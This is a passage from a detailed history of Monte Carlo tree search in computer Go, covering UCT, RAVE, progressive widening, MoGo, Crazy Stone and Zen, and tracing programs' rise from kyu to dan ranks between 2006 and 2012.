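| 262,144 | −0.6 (1.9) | +0.3 (1.5) | 0.0 (1.4) |

The average was too low and the maximum too high at every number of playouts he tested, and the maximum became more accurate than the average only at about 65,000 playouts. Mix therefore started near the average and moved towards the best move's value as playouts accumulated. On a 9×9 board, the average initially had the weight of 162 playouts. If a position had 200 playouts, 20 of them through its best move, that move's value made up 20/(20 + 162), or 11%, of the position's value. With 1,296 playouts, 800 of them through the best move, the share was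 83%.

The comparison is biased toward Mix because Coulom had no perfect values to measure against, so he used the value that Mix itself gave after twice as many playouts. He had also tuned his formulas to agree with their own later estimates. This matters little for the other two methods at small numbers of playouts, where an error of 37 points is far too large to come from the reference values.

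Coulom credited the progress over earlier algorithms mainly to Mix. Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, which by then used Monte Carlo search with Bouzy's pruning, but the two programs also had different playouts, so the match doesn't measure how much the new rules contributed. By November 2007, Coulom was presenting UCT with plain averages. Gelly and Silver report that the average was the most robust choice in Go. One likely reason is that an error matters only when it changes the order of the moves, and averages that are half a point too low for every move don't change the order.

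### What the convergence proof establishes

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts, n, grows without limit. They also proved that the average error in the estimated value at the top of the tree shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of (log n)/n. Both results hold even when the playouts are completely random, provided that c is large enough, because the growing tree eventually corrects the playouts' mistakes. Playouts without a tree have no such guarantee, as the example of the threat shows.

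"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" tested UCT on small artificial games with random values, such as one that lasted 20 turns with a choice of two moves each turn. The error rate of plain Monte Carlo search levelled off above zero, while UCT's kept falling towards zero. UCT needed about as many playouts as alpha-beta search needed final positions. But the tests used a modified bonus that shrank with depth, and the games were far smaller than Go.

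The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the number of playouts that a Go program can afford. An intermediate result bounds the probability of a wrong choice at a single position by a constant times

(1/n)^((ρ/2)·(Δ/36)²)

where Δ is the gap in win rate between the best move and the second best, and ρ is a positive constant that they don't specify. If Δ is ten percentage points and ρ is 1, the exponent is about 0.000004. Halving the bound then means multiplying the number of playouts by a number with some 78,000 digits. The real error can fall much faster than the bound, and in the artificial games it did, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

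UCT is that slow in some trees, as Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos described in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). The number of times UCT tries an unpromising move grows only as the logarithm of the total number of playouts. Giving such a move 10 playouts takes roughly e^10, or 22,000, playouts from the position before it. If that position is also reached by an unpromising move, the one before it needs roughly e^22,000. UCT can therefore miss a winning line that starts with several bad-looking moves for longer than any computer could search. Coquelin and Munos modified the bonus, which improved the worst case, but the number of playouts needed could still grow as the exponential of an exponential of the depth.

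The proof also has a gap. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out that one step treats certain results as independent, although each playout's path depends on earlier ones. They doubt the step can be repaired as it stands, because averages under this kind of bonus settle more slowly than the argument requires, even in an ordinary bandit problem. They prove convergence for a different bonus, proportional to N_total^(1/4) / N^(1/2), which grows faster for neglected moves. Their result leaves the original claim about UCT unproved but doesn't show that it is false. Their proof covers decisions by a single player, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites later work that extends it to problems involving chance.

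None of this made much difference to Go programmers, who never had enough playouts for the limit to matter. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues more generally that worst-case results don't explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the few playouts available during a game. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, UCT works best when a shallow search and a deeper one give similar values, so that early averages already favour the right moves.

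## Why did the method win first on the small board, and what made it work on the full one?

Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin, a tournament for game-playing programs. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (Wang and Gelly, 2007) lists GNU Go, Aya and Go Intellect among the programs Crazy Stone beat. On the full board, the same search played at a beginner's level. By late 2007 Crazy Stone and MoGo had overtaken the classical programs there too, and tests from those months show which additions were responsible.

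### Crazy Stone in 2006

Crazy Stone was weaker than its medal suggests. Coulom had also won a six-round tournament on KGS with it, and he thought luck was probably one of the main reasons. In 100-game matches on 9×9 against GNU Go, which needed about 22 seconds a game, Crazy Stone won only 25% with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. These scores put it about 190 Elo points behind GNU Go at 4 minutes and 100 points behind at 16.

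Coulom concluded that the program scaled well with computing time, but the evidence was weak. He labels his margins of 4 to 5 percentage points as 95% confidence intervals, but for 100 games a margin of that size is one standard error, and the 95% interval is about twice as wide. The rise in win rate from 25% to 36% could therefore be partly chance.

Most of the losses came from tactics too deep for the search, such as ladders and long capturing races, while the wins came from better whole-board play. Crazy Stone's playouts already contained a little Go knowledge. An ordinary move had a weight of 1, a move that saved a block in atari (with one liberty left) had a weight of 1,000 per stone, and a move that captured an enemy block had a weight of at least 10,000 per stone.

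In November 2007 Coulom put this early version at about 10 kyu on 9×9 and about 30 kyu, the bottom of the scale, on 19×19. He had already written in his 2006 paper that searching the whole board didn't seem reasonable on 19×19, and suggested searching for tactical goals instead.

### Why the full board was so much harder

An empty 9×9 board allows 81 × 80, or 6,480, pairs of a first move and a reply, while an empty 19×19 board allows almost 130,000. A program that spreads 50,000 playouts evenly can try every pair seven or eight times on the small board, but fewer than half of the pairs on the full board. UCT spreads its playouts unevenly, but it has to try each move before it can favour any, so on 19×19 it spends most of its time on first tries, and its choices below the first move or two are close to random.

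Each playout also takes longer, because there is a larger board to fill. On the computer Coulom used in 2007, Crazy Stone ran 15,500 playouts a second from an empty 9×9 board and 3,700 from an empty 19×19 board. The larger board also has 4.5 times as many moves to try, so giving each move the same number of playouts takes about 19 times as long.

The same number of playouts is also less informative on the full board. In their December 2006 talk *MoGo*, Gelly, Wang and colleagues said that playouts evaluate early positions poorly and lose precision as games get longer. A good move early in a full-board game is followed by hundreds of random ones, any of which can undo its effect, so it changes the win rate very little. The program needs more playouts to distinguish it from a mediocre move.

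### MoGo's playouts answer the last move

MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. Its first version, with almost purely random playouts, had a CGOS rating of about 1650 on 9×9 in July 2006. By November, MoGo's rating was near 2200, and its programmers credited much of the gain to better playouts.

After each move in a playout, MoGo picks the reply by the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the last move put some of the player's stones in atari, play a random move that saves them.
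2. If a move on one of the eight points around the last move matches a pattern, play one of the matching moves at random.
3. If any enemy stones can be captured, capture some.
4. Otherwise, play any legal move at random.

Wang wrote the patterns by hand. Each covers a 3×3 square centred on the candidate move, and they describe a few common shapes: cutting two enemy blocks apart, bending around the end of an enemy block (a hane), and some moves at the edge of the board. The whole set fits on part of a page, whereas a classical program had thousands of patterns.

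Where MoGo looked for matches mattered most. When Wang and Gelly let the playouts use the same patterns anywhere on the board, the evaluations became less accurate. They concluded that sensible sequences matter more in a playout than good individual moves. The earlier example of the pointless threat shows why sensible sequences help. If White refuted the threat in half the playouts, its apparent win rate would drop from 88% to 50%, and Black would prefer the sound move that wins 60% even before the tree had grown.

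On 9×9, with 70,000 playouts per move, Wang and Gelly's program won 41% of its games against GNU Go with random playouts and 80% with the new ones. Gelly and colleagues gave similar results in their talk, presumably also for 9×9:

| MoGo's playouts | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 46.9% |
| August 2006 | 65% |
| September 2006 | 70.5% |
| October 2006 | 77.5% |
| November 2006 | 81% |

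Both comparisons fix the number of playouts, so they leave out the time spent matching patterns. An improvement of about 300 Elo points at equal playouts would be somewhat smaller at equal time.

### Learning patterns from human games

Coulom replaced hand-written rules with patterns learned from game records. His method, which Coulom, in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), describes, treats every move in a record as the winner of a contest against all the other legal moves. Each feature of a move, such as capturing a block or lying next to the last move, has a strength γ. The strength of a move is the product of the strengths of its features, and the chance that a strong player picks it is

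P(move i) = γ_i / (γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_n)

where n is the number of legal moves. The program adjusts the strengths until the moves in the records become as probable as possible.

Saving a block that the opponent has just put in atari has a strength of 11.4, or 0.7 if the block is caught in a ladder. In Coulom's example, a saving move that is also two lines from the edge, close to the last two moves and in an undecided area has a strength of 11.37 × 1.49 × 2.84 × 3.08 × 1.41, or about 209. If there were 200 other legal moves with a strength of 1 each, the formula would give this one a 51% chance of being chosen.

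Coulom trained the system on 652 games between strong KGS players, which took about an hour. In 551 other games, its first choice matched the human move 34.9% of the time. He considered this the best rate in any academic paper, though other researchers had used different test games. But he called a program that always played the top choice "terribly weak", because it made huge blunders among its good-looking moves.

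In playouts, Crazy Stone used only 3×3 shapes and a few simple features, because the full set was too slow. One of these features, being next to the previous move, had a strength of 11. Crazy Stone had therefore learned from human games to favor local replies, a preference that MoGo's programmers had written in by hand.

Neither approach guarantees good playouts, because a stronger playout player doesn't necessarily give more accurate averages. A player that defends well but attacks badly may easily beat a random player, yet its playouts will overrate every group under attack. Gelly and Silver trained a playout player through self-play, and Huang (2011) reports in *New Heuristics for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that it beat MoGo's hand-written rules by a wide margin. But Gelly and Silver warn that such a player often fails to improve the search that uses it.

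Simulation balancing, which David Silver and Gerald Tesauro proposed in 2009, addresses this by training the playouts for accuracy instead of strength. It adjusts them until their average result in a set of positions matches that of a much deeper search. Both sides may still blunder during a playout, as long as their blunders cancel out. Huang tried it in his program Erica and found it about 90 Elo points better on 9×9 than Coulom's learning method. It came too late to explain the breakthrough of 2006 and 2007, and the 90-point gain applies only to the small board.

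### RAVE

Even with better playouts, the program still has too few of them for each move. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), Gelly and Silver addressed this with rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which applies Brügmann's earlier shortcut at every position in the tree. RAVE estimates a move's value at a position from all playouts that pass through that position and include the same move by the same player at any later point.

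This gives the program far more data about each move. In a playout that fills the board, each player moves on about half the points. After 1,000 playouts from an empty 19×19 board, an average move has been tried first in about three of them, but has been played at some point in several hundred.

The estimate is also biased, since a move that works now may be useless ten moves later. MoGo therefore combined it with the ordinary win rate:

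value = (1 − β) · Q + β · Q_R

where

- Q is the win rate of playouts that continued with the move from this position,
- Q_R is the win rate of playouts in which the player made the move at any later point, and
- β is the weight on the RAVE estimate, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

At first, Gelly and Silver set the weight with

β = √(k / (3N + k))

where N is the number of playouts through the position and k is the number at which both estimates count equally. Suppose k is 1,000, and a move has won 20% of its own playouts but 60% of those counted by RAVE. After 100 playouts through the position, β is 0.88 and the combined value is 55%. If the two rates stay the same until 10,000 playouts, β falls to 0.18 and the value to 27%. A misleading RAVE estimate can therefore delay a good move for a long time, but it can't exclude the move for good.

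Gelly and Silver (2008) added MoGo's improvements one at a time in *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 × 9 Computer Go*. Each version used 3,000 playouts per move and played several thousand 9×9 games against GNU Go. The last column converts the win rates to Elo points.

| Version of MoGo | Wins against GNU Go | Implied lead over GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| UCT with uniformly random playouts | 1.8% | −690 |
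| MoGo's pattern playouts added | 23.9% | −200 |
| RAVE added | 60.5% | +70 |
| Learned starting values added | 69% | +140 |

The starting values came from another Go program, RLGO, whose formula scores small local shapes of stones with weights learned through self-play. Each new move's starting value counted as much as about 50 playouts.

On these figures, the patterns gained about 490 points, RAVE 275 and the starting values 65. The gain of 490 applies only to a small number of playouts. With 70,000 per move, Wang and Gelly's results imply a gain of about 300, even though their playouts were at least as well developed as those behind the 490 figure. A bigger tree makes up for some of the playouts' mistakes. The figure for RAVE is slightly high because it comes from the best setting of k. Across all the settings Gelly and Silver tried, RAVE raised the win rate from 24% to between 50% and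 60%.

They later replaced the formula for β with one that minimises the expected error of the combined value:

β = m / (n + m + 4nmb²)

where n is the number of the move's own playouts, m is the number that RAVE counts, and b is the typical bias of the RAVE estimate. With n = 10, m = 100 and b = 0.1, β is 100/150, or 0.67. With 100 times as many playouts of each kind, it is only 0.02. The new formula added 80 Elo points on 9×9 and more than 100 on 19×19, where moves have fewer playouts of their own.

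RAVE also made the exploration bonus, which had distinguished UCT from simpler tree searches, unnecessary. In Gelly and Silver's tests, with up to tens of thousands of playouts per move, MoGo played best with the bonus set to zero. They suggest this is because RAVE keeps updating the value of moves that the program hasn't tried at that position.

### Searching fewer moves

MoGo's programmers had already relaxed the rule that UCT must try every move once. They gave untried moves a fixed score of about 1 instead of an infinite one, so the program could repeat a move that kept winning before trying all the others. The change added about 50 Elo points.

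On larger boards, restricting MoGo's tree search to the neighbourhood of certain groups cut the number of candidate moves in the opening to fewer than 50. On 13×13, with 70,000 playouts per move, this raised its win rate against GNU Go from 27% to 56%. The drawback is that the search does not consider moves elsewhere on the board. The first MoGo report, *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*, claimed a top level only on 9×9 and 13×13.

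Coulom's solution was progressive widening. When a position enters the tree, Crazy Stone runs as many playouts from it as the board has points, 361 on 19×19, using the playout rules to choose the moves. It then ranks the legal moves with the full set of learned features and searches only the best few, adding others as playouts accumulate. The n-th move joins the search after t_{n−1} playouts, where

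t_0 = 0 and t_{n+1} = t_n + 40 × 1.4^n

This works out to 100 × (1.4^(n−1) − 1) playouts for the n-th move. The table shows how slowly the search widens.

| Rank of the move | Playouts before it joins the search |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 284 |
| 10 | about 2,000 |
| 20 | about 60,000 |
| 30 | about 1.7 million |

With 10,000 playouts, Crazy Stone considers 14 moves at a position instead of 300 or more, so it can look several moves further ahead. No move is ruled out permanently, but in practice a vital move that the patterns rank 30th won't be searched in a normal game.

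Guillaume Chaslot and colleagues invented the same technique independently. Huang reports that they combined it with a bonus for moves that are good according to Go knowledge, and that their program Mango's win rate against GNU Go rose from 25% to 58% in 200 games on 13×13. That is a gain of about 250 Elo points, close to the 215 that MoGo gained from its restriction on the same board.

### Coulom's 2007 test

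Coulom tested the learned patterns and progressive widening against GNU Go. His program ran on a single 2.2 GHz processor, and each version played 170 games on the 9×9 board and 192 on the 19×19 board.

| Board | Patterns in playouts | Progressive widening | Minutes per game | Wins | Implied lead over GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | no | no | 1.5 | 38.2% | −80 |
| 9×9 | yes | no | 1.5 | 68.2% | +130 |
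| 9×9 | yes | yes | 1.5 | 90.6% | +390 |
| 19×19 | no | no | 32 | 0.0% | below −700 |
| 19×19 | yes | no | 32 | 0.0% | below −700 |
| 19×19 | yes | yes | 32 | 37.5% | −90 |
| 19×19 | yes | yes | 128 | 57.1% | +50 |

These versions had equal time rather than equal playouts, so the results reflect the time spent using the patterns. The limit for the two versions that never won is −700 because a program with a true win rate above about 1.5% would probably have won at least one game in 192.

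A lack of playouts doesn't explain the zeros on the large board. If a 9×9 game lasts 50 moves and a 19×19 game 250, the time limits of 1.5 and 32 minutes both allow roughly 56,000 playouts per move. With that many, the plain program was within 100 rating points of GNU Go on the small board but could not compete with it on the large one.

On 9×9, patterns in the playouts gained about 215 points and widening added another 260. On 19×19, widening gained more than 600. The playout patterns may also have improved the program a great deal on the full board without making it good enough to win a game. Coulom didn't test widening with plain playouts, so we can't tell from the table how much of the final result depended on having both.

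Widening needs a way to rank moves, so it isn't purely an improvement in search. Crazy Stone ranked them using patterns learned from human games. Neither tree search with purely random playouts nor the patterns alone produced the full-board gain. A program that simply followed the patterns blundered constantly.

This combination needed much less knowledge than the classical programs. Crazy Stone learned its patterns in an hour, and these only had to rank a reasonable move near the top, because the playouts then sorted the good moves from the bad.

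Gelly and Silver describe another way to achieve this besides progressive widening. They call RAVE and their starting values soft pruning, because both steer playouts towards a few promising moves without cutting off the rest. MoGo used these methods when it won the 19×19 tournament at the 2007 Olympiad, and it reached 2 kyu on KGS.

### Crazy Stone passes the classical programs

By November 2007, Crazy Stone had beaten the classical program KCC Igo 15–4 on 19×19. With only 19 games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%, but even the low end favours Crazy Stone. Coulom also reported that Crazy Stone was ranked 2 kyu on KGS, three or four grades above the best classical programs.

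Crazy Stone's earlier results against GNU Go gave little reason to expect such a high rank. It had won 57% of games, a lead of about 50 Elo points or less than half a grade, and had needed more than two hours per game to do so. Later improvements or a faster computer may explain part of the difference. The change of opponents may also have contributed, since results between programs tend to understate how well MCTS programs do against people.

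## How far did programs climb between 2007 and 2012?

In 2007 the best programs on KGS ranked 2 kyu. By June 2011 one of them held 5 dan in fast games, and by early 2012 it held that rank in slower games too. On the 9×9 board, programs had occasionally beaten professionals in even games since 2007, but in 2012 they still lost most of these games.

### Even games on the 9×9 board

MoGo beat Guo Juan, a 5 dan professional, in June 2007. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* counts this as the first win by a program against a professional. Each side had 10 minutes, and Guo won the other two games. Wedd's list of matches on computer-go.info does not make clear whether White received komi, so the games may not have been quite even.

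In March 2008 MoGo played Catalin Taranu, another 5 dan professional, in Paris with 30 minutes each. It was supposed to run on a 256-core cluster, but according to computer-go.info the cluster failed during the first game and MoGo finished on an ordinary 4-core computer. Taranu won that game and the third. In the second he tried to establish three separate groups, couldn't keep them all alive, and resigned.

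In August 2009, Fuego, a program from Müller's group in Alberta, became the first to beat a top professional. It split two games with Zhou Junxun, a 9 dan who had won a major international title in 2007. Fuego also won the 9×9 gold medal at the 2009 Computer Olympiad, according to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Research*.

Fuego had White in the game it won. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues (2010) report in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* that no program playing Black beat Zhou at the event. The colours matter because, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Human vs. Computer Go*, a komi of 7½ may favour White on 9×9. MoGo did beat Zhou that October while playing Black in a game with 45 minutes per player, but it lost two faster games to him.

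The overall record against professionals shows less progress than these wins suggest. By a count of the even games on computer-go.info, including Guo's, programs won 8 of 31 (26%) from 2007 to 2009 and 26 of 91 (29%) from 2010 to 2012. This is no clear improvement, although the opponents and the hardware kept changing. In June 2011, ten professionals ranked 1 to 5 dan won 21 of 30 games against MoGo running on 64 cores. In November 2012, three professionals won all six of their games against Zen, by then the strongest program on the full board.

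The professionals also adjusted quickly. MoGo played seven strong humans on 9×9 at the Taiwan Open in February 2009, and in every pairing where both sides won a game, the human lost the first. Zhou gave an example from a 2008 match, in which he realised at move 11 that his position was already lost, set a trap, and won because MoGo fell into it.

### KGS ranks on the full board

Most of the progress on 19×19 after 2008 came from Zen, a program written by Yoji Ojima in Japan. It won the Computer Olympiad in 2009 and 2011. *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* lists Many Faces of Go as the server's annual computer champion for 2010 and Zen for 2011 and 2012.

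The table combines several accounts of when programs reached each rank. Where it gives no hardware or time limit, the accounts don't record one.

| KGS rank | Program | Date | Hardware and time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kyu | Crazy Stone, MoGo | 2007 | |
| 1 dan | Zen | 2009 | |
| 3 dan, reached | Zen | 2009 | fast games |
| 3 dan, held | Zen | August 2010 | |
| 4 dan | Zen | 2011 | |
| 5 dan, for a few days | Crazy Stone | by June 2011 | about 15 seconds a move |
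| 5 dan, held | Zen | June 2011 | six PCs with 26 cores, about 15 seconds a move |
| 5 dan, held | Zen | early 2012 | 20 minutes, then 30 seconds a move |

Sources disagree about when programs reached 3 dan and 5 dan. computer-go.info dates Zen's rise to 3 dan to 2009, but players on the forum Life in 19x19 announced it in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* in August 2010. Zen probably reached the rank briefly in 2009 but held it only from summer 2010. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a thread from June 2011, forum member yoyoma distinguishes between reaching a rank and holding it. Sensei's Library, whose list Grace used, dates ranks by the same 20-game rule as Gelly and Silver.

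A match from December 2009 supports the earlier date for Zen's strength, though not for its holding a stable rank. Zen, running on a 16-core cluster, won one of four games against an established KGS 5 dan, with 30 minutes per player plus overtime. That score would put Zen about one grade lower, at 4 dan, but an estimate from four games could easily be off by a grade or two.

Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 in fast games on a cluster, but 2012 is the safer date for ordinary games. The cluster version, Zen19D, held 5 dan in June 2011. Its operator, Hideki Katoh, estimated it at 5 dan in blitz and 4 dan in longer games, and yoyoma also thought such programs typically lost about a stone at slower settings. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post, gives Zen 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, probably based on Zen's ordinary account. A comment under the post says that Zen19S, which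 played slower games, was a solid 5 dan by early 2012.

Wedd considers KGS ranks, including 5 dan, slightly weaker than the same European ranks. The blogger had argued that Zen was probably stronger than almost all European tournament players. Two commenters on his post, one of them a European 3 dan, put Zen at about European 3 dan, and he accepted the correction.

Programs rarely entered ordinary human tournaments, which would have settled how strong they were. Many Faces entered one in September 2008, the Cotsen Open in the United States. Running on two cores, it won three of five even games against players ranked 3 to 5 kyu, which suggests a strength of about 3 kyu.

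Zen's rise also depended on more than search. Ojima kept the code private, but a commenter familiar with the field reported that its playouts had contained hand-written Go knowledge from the beginning. Zen was also known to use many patterns and special code for ladders and capturing races. It ran only several thousand of these slow playouts per move, far fewer than simpler programs did.

### Handicap games against professionals

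In August 2008 MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, an 8 dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap, the first win by a program over a professional on the full board. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 800 nodes. Less than four years later Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan, with a five-stone handicap and then with four stones, running on four PCs with 22 cores in total.

The table, based on computer-go.info, also includes many of the losses. The last column gives break-even ranks, calculated with Wedd's exchange rates as for the Ing games and rounded to half a grade. All the opponents' ranks are professional.

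| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones | Program's wins | Break-even amateur rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2008 | MoGo | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 9 | 0 of 1 | 2 kyu |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |
| Sep 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |
| Sep 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 7 | 0 of 2 | 2 dan |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 dan |
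| Feb 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 | 1 of 4 | 2½ dan |
| Feb 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 dan |
| Aug 2009 | Many Faces, Zen, MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 | 0 of 3 | 2½ dan |
| Nov 2009 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 | 0 of 1 | 2 dan |
| Jul 2010 | MoGo | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 dan |
| Oct 2010 | Erica | Fujisawa Rina, 1 dan | 6 | 0 of 1 | 1 dan |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 | 1 of 1 | 2 dan |
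| May 2011 | Pachi | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 | 1 of 1 | 2½ dan |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Hayashi Kozo, 6 dan | 5 | 1 of 1 | 3½ dan |
| Dec 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei, 9 dan | 6 | 1 of 1 | 3½ dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5 | 1 of 1 | 4½ dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 | 1 of 1 | 5½ dan |
| Jun 2012 | Zen | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 4 | 1 of 1 | 5½ dan |
| Jun 2012 | Zen | Joanne Missingham, 6 dan | 4 | 0 of 1 | 4½ dan |
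| Aug 2012 | Crazy Stone | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 4 | 1 of 2 | 4 dan |

The European convention for professional ranks would raise these figures by roughly half a grade. Fujisawa was 12 when she beat Erica. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly developed Pachi.

A single win is weak evidence of strength, and the famous wins are a selected sample. From 2008 to 2010, programs played 14 games with seven stones against 8 and 9 dan professionals, and won only one, MoGo's game against Zhou in February 2009. A program with a 10% chance of winning each game would have a 77% chance of winning at least one of the 14. Rimmel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on MoGo, concluded that winning with seven stones against a top professional was still almost impossible.

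One win in 14 corresponds to a deficit of about 450 Elo points, or two to three and a half grades. Subtracting that from the break-even rank gives 1 or 2 kyu, at a time when Zen was already ranked in the dan grades on KGS. These games are too few to rule out a strength of about 1½ dan, but they don't support the estimate of 2½ dan from Zhou's one loss alone. MoGo also lost two seven-stone games that month to a professional 2 dan. That handicap should have given a 1 kyu program an even chance.

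Zen's results in 2012 are much stronger evidence because it kept winning. Besides the games in the table, it won two four-stone games against professionals in Tainan and one against Ha Yongil, a 5 dan, in November. In all, it won five of six four-stone games, whose break-even ranks ranged from about 3½ to 5½ dan. A program with an even chance in every game would win at least five of six about one time in nine. By Wedd's rates, then, Zen was probably about 5 dan or a little better.

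These games may overstate the program's strength. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people play one or two levels below their usual strength against a program they meet for the first time, partly because they use some moves to test it. This would bring Zen down to 3 or 4 dan. But the correction hardly applies to Zhou, who had been playing against programs since 2008 and still lost with a four-stone handicap.

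### John Tromp's bet

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a computer scientist who was then a Dutch 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

Tromp and Cook settled the bet in London in the last days of December 2010, when Tromp was a strong European 2 dan. Under the terms described on computer-go.info, the match was to last up to seven games, with 90 minutes per player plus overtime. This gave Tromp far more time to think than a typical opponent on KGS had. They considered $5,000 a reasonable limit for the hardware, and the computer had to be in the room for the first two games.

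Ojima had said that Zen wouldn't take part, so Cook used Many Faces, which by this time was also an MCTS program. In a forum poll for *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven chose the computer. Tromp won the first four games, which decided the match. One forum member thought the games made neither the computer nor human play look good.

Tromp agreed to a rematch in January 2012, this time against Zen. According to the American Go E-Journal, he played over KGS from his home in New York while Zen ran in Japan. Each side again had 90 minutes of main time, and Zen used a single 12-core computer. Zen won three games to one.

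The same person played both matches at nearly the same pace, so the comparison avoids the usual problem of human opponents with different ranks. But the change from 0–4 to 3–1 doesn't measure a year's progress, because the matches involved different programs. Many Faces probably wasn't the strongest program in 2010. Zen had already held a 3 dan rank on KGS that August, and nobody knows how it would have done in London.

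Each match was also very short. A program as strong as Tromp would lose four games in a row one time in 16, and would win a best-of-five match by 3–1 or better five times in 16. If Zen's 75% score reflected its true strength, it was about 190 Elo points, or one grade, stronger than Tromp. That would make it a European 3 dan, the same rank the two commenters had estimated for a program that KGS ranked 5 dan.

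## How large was the jump against the earlier trend?

The best classical programs ranked about 6 kyu on KGS in 2006, and Zen held 5 dan there in early 2012. That is ten grades in six years, or about 1.7 a year. At the 1990s rate of 0.9 grades a year, the same climb would have taken about eleven years, roughly five more than it did. Six years at that rate would have taken programs up only 5.4 grades, to between 1 kyu and 1 dan in 2012.

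The 1990s rate is uncertain. The Ing games are consistent with 0.75 to 1.2 grades a year, which puts the lead in 2012 at about seven years for the lowest rate and about two for the highest. The gain looks far larger against the slow years just before MCTS, when classical programs were improving by perhaps a third of a grade a year, or not at all. At a third of a grade a year, ten grades would have taken thirty years.

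Measuring in Elo points also makes the gain look larger. On the European table, the ten grades from 6 kyu to 5 dan add up to about 1,650 points. Programs in the 1990s were rising through weaker ranks, where a grade is worth at most 134 points, so they gained at most about 120 points a year. At that pace, 1,650 points would have taken about fourteen years. If Labelle is right that kyu grades are worth much less than the table shows, it would have taken longer.

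### How dates, hardware and rating scales change the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and compares each result with the rate of 0.9 grades a year. All dates are in whole years.

| Assumption | Grades gained | Years taken | Grades per year | Years needed at 0.9 a year | Lead over the trend, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kyu in 2006 to 5 dan in 2012 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
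| Start at 5 kyu in 2006 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Start at 8 kyu in 2000 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Start at 6 kyu in 1997 | 10 | 15 | 0.7 | 11.1 | −3.9 |
| End at 5 dan in 2011, fast games | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| End at 6 dan in 2012, fast games | 11 | 6 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| End at 7 dan in 2016 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| End at 3 dan in 2012, for a home computer or on the European scale | 8 | 6 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 2.9 |

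The size of the jump depends mostly on the start date used for the earlier trend. Handtalk's wins in 1997 put it at about 6 kyu. If programs had kept gaining 0.9 grades a year from there, they would have reached about 3 dan by 2006 and 8½ dan, roughly professional strength, by 2012. By that standard, MCTS made up only part of the progress that programs had missed during the stall. That estimate for Handtalk is probably too high, but starting in 1991 gives a similar result. Programs gained 16½ grades in the 21 years from Goliath's 12½ kyu in 1991 to Zen's 5 dan in 2012, or 0.8 a year, slightly below the 1990s rate.

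The end date matters less, as long as it falls in 2011 or 2012. yoyoma reported in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (March 2012) that Zen's fastest account had reached 6 dan, and two days later that it had won 62% of 58 rated games at that level. Those were fast games, so 5 dan is the safer end point. Zen didn't reach 7 dan on KGS until January 2016.

Differences in hardware and in rating scales could each account for about two grades of the gain. Mike Novack, posting in the same thread in 2016, guessed that Zen would be a few stones weaker on a home computer than on the machines it used on KGS, or only one or two if its programmer adjusted it for the slower hardware. Home computers are a fair comparison in one respect, because the classical programs of 2006 ran on them.

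The rating scale affects the gain only if the gap between KGS ranks and other ranks is wider at 5 dan than at 6 kyu. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes the KGS scale as slightly weaker than the European one, close to the American one and rather stronger than the Japanese one. Two commenters put Zen at European 3 dan when it was ranked 5 dan on KGS. If KGS ranks are two grades too generous at every level, the gain is still ten grades, but if they are too generous only for dan players, it is eight. If Zen is also two stones weaker on a home computer, the gain falls from eight grades to six, less than a year ahead of the trend.

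### Most of the lead came in the first year

Programs didn't climb evenly between 2006 and 2012.

| Period | Best program's rank on KGS | Grades gained | Grades per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2007 | 6 kyu to 2 kyu | 4 | 4 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 2 kyu to 1 dan | 2 | 1 |
| 2009 to 2012 | 1 dan to 5 dan | 4 | 1.3 |

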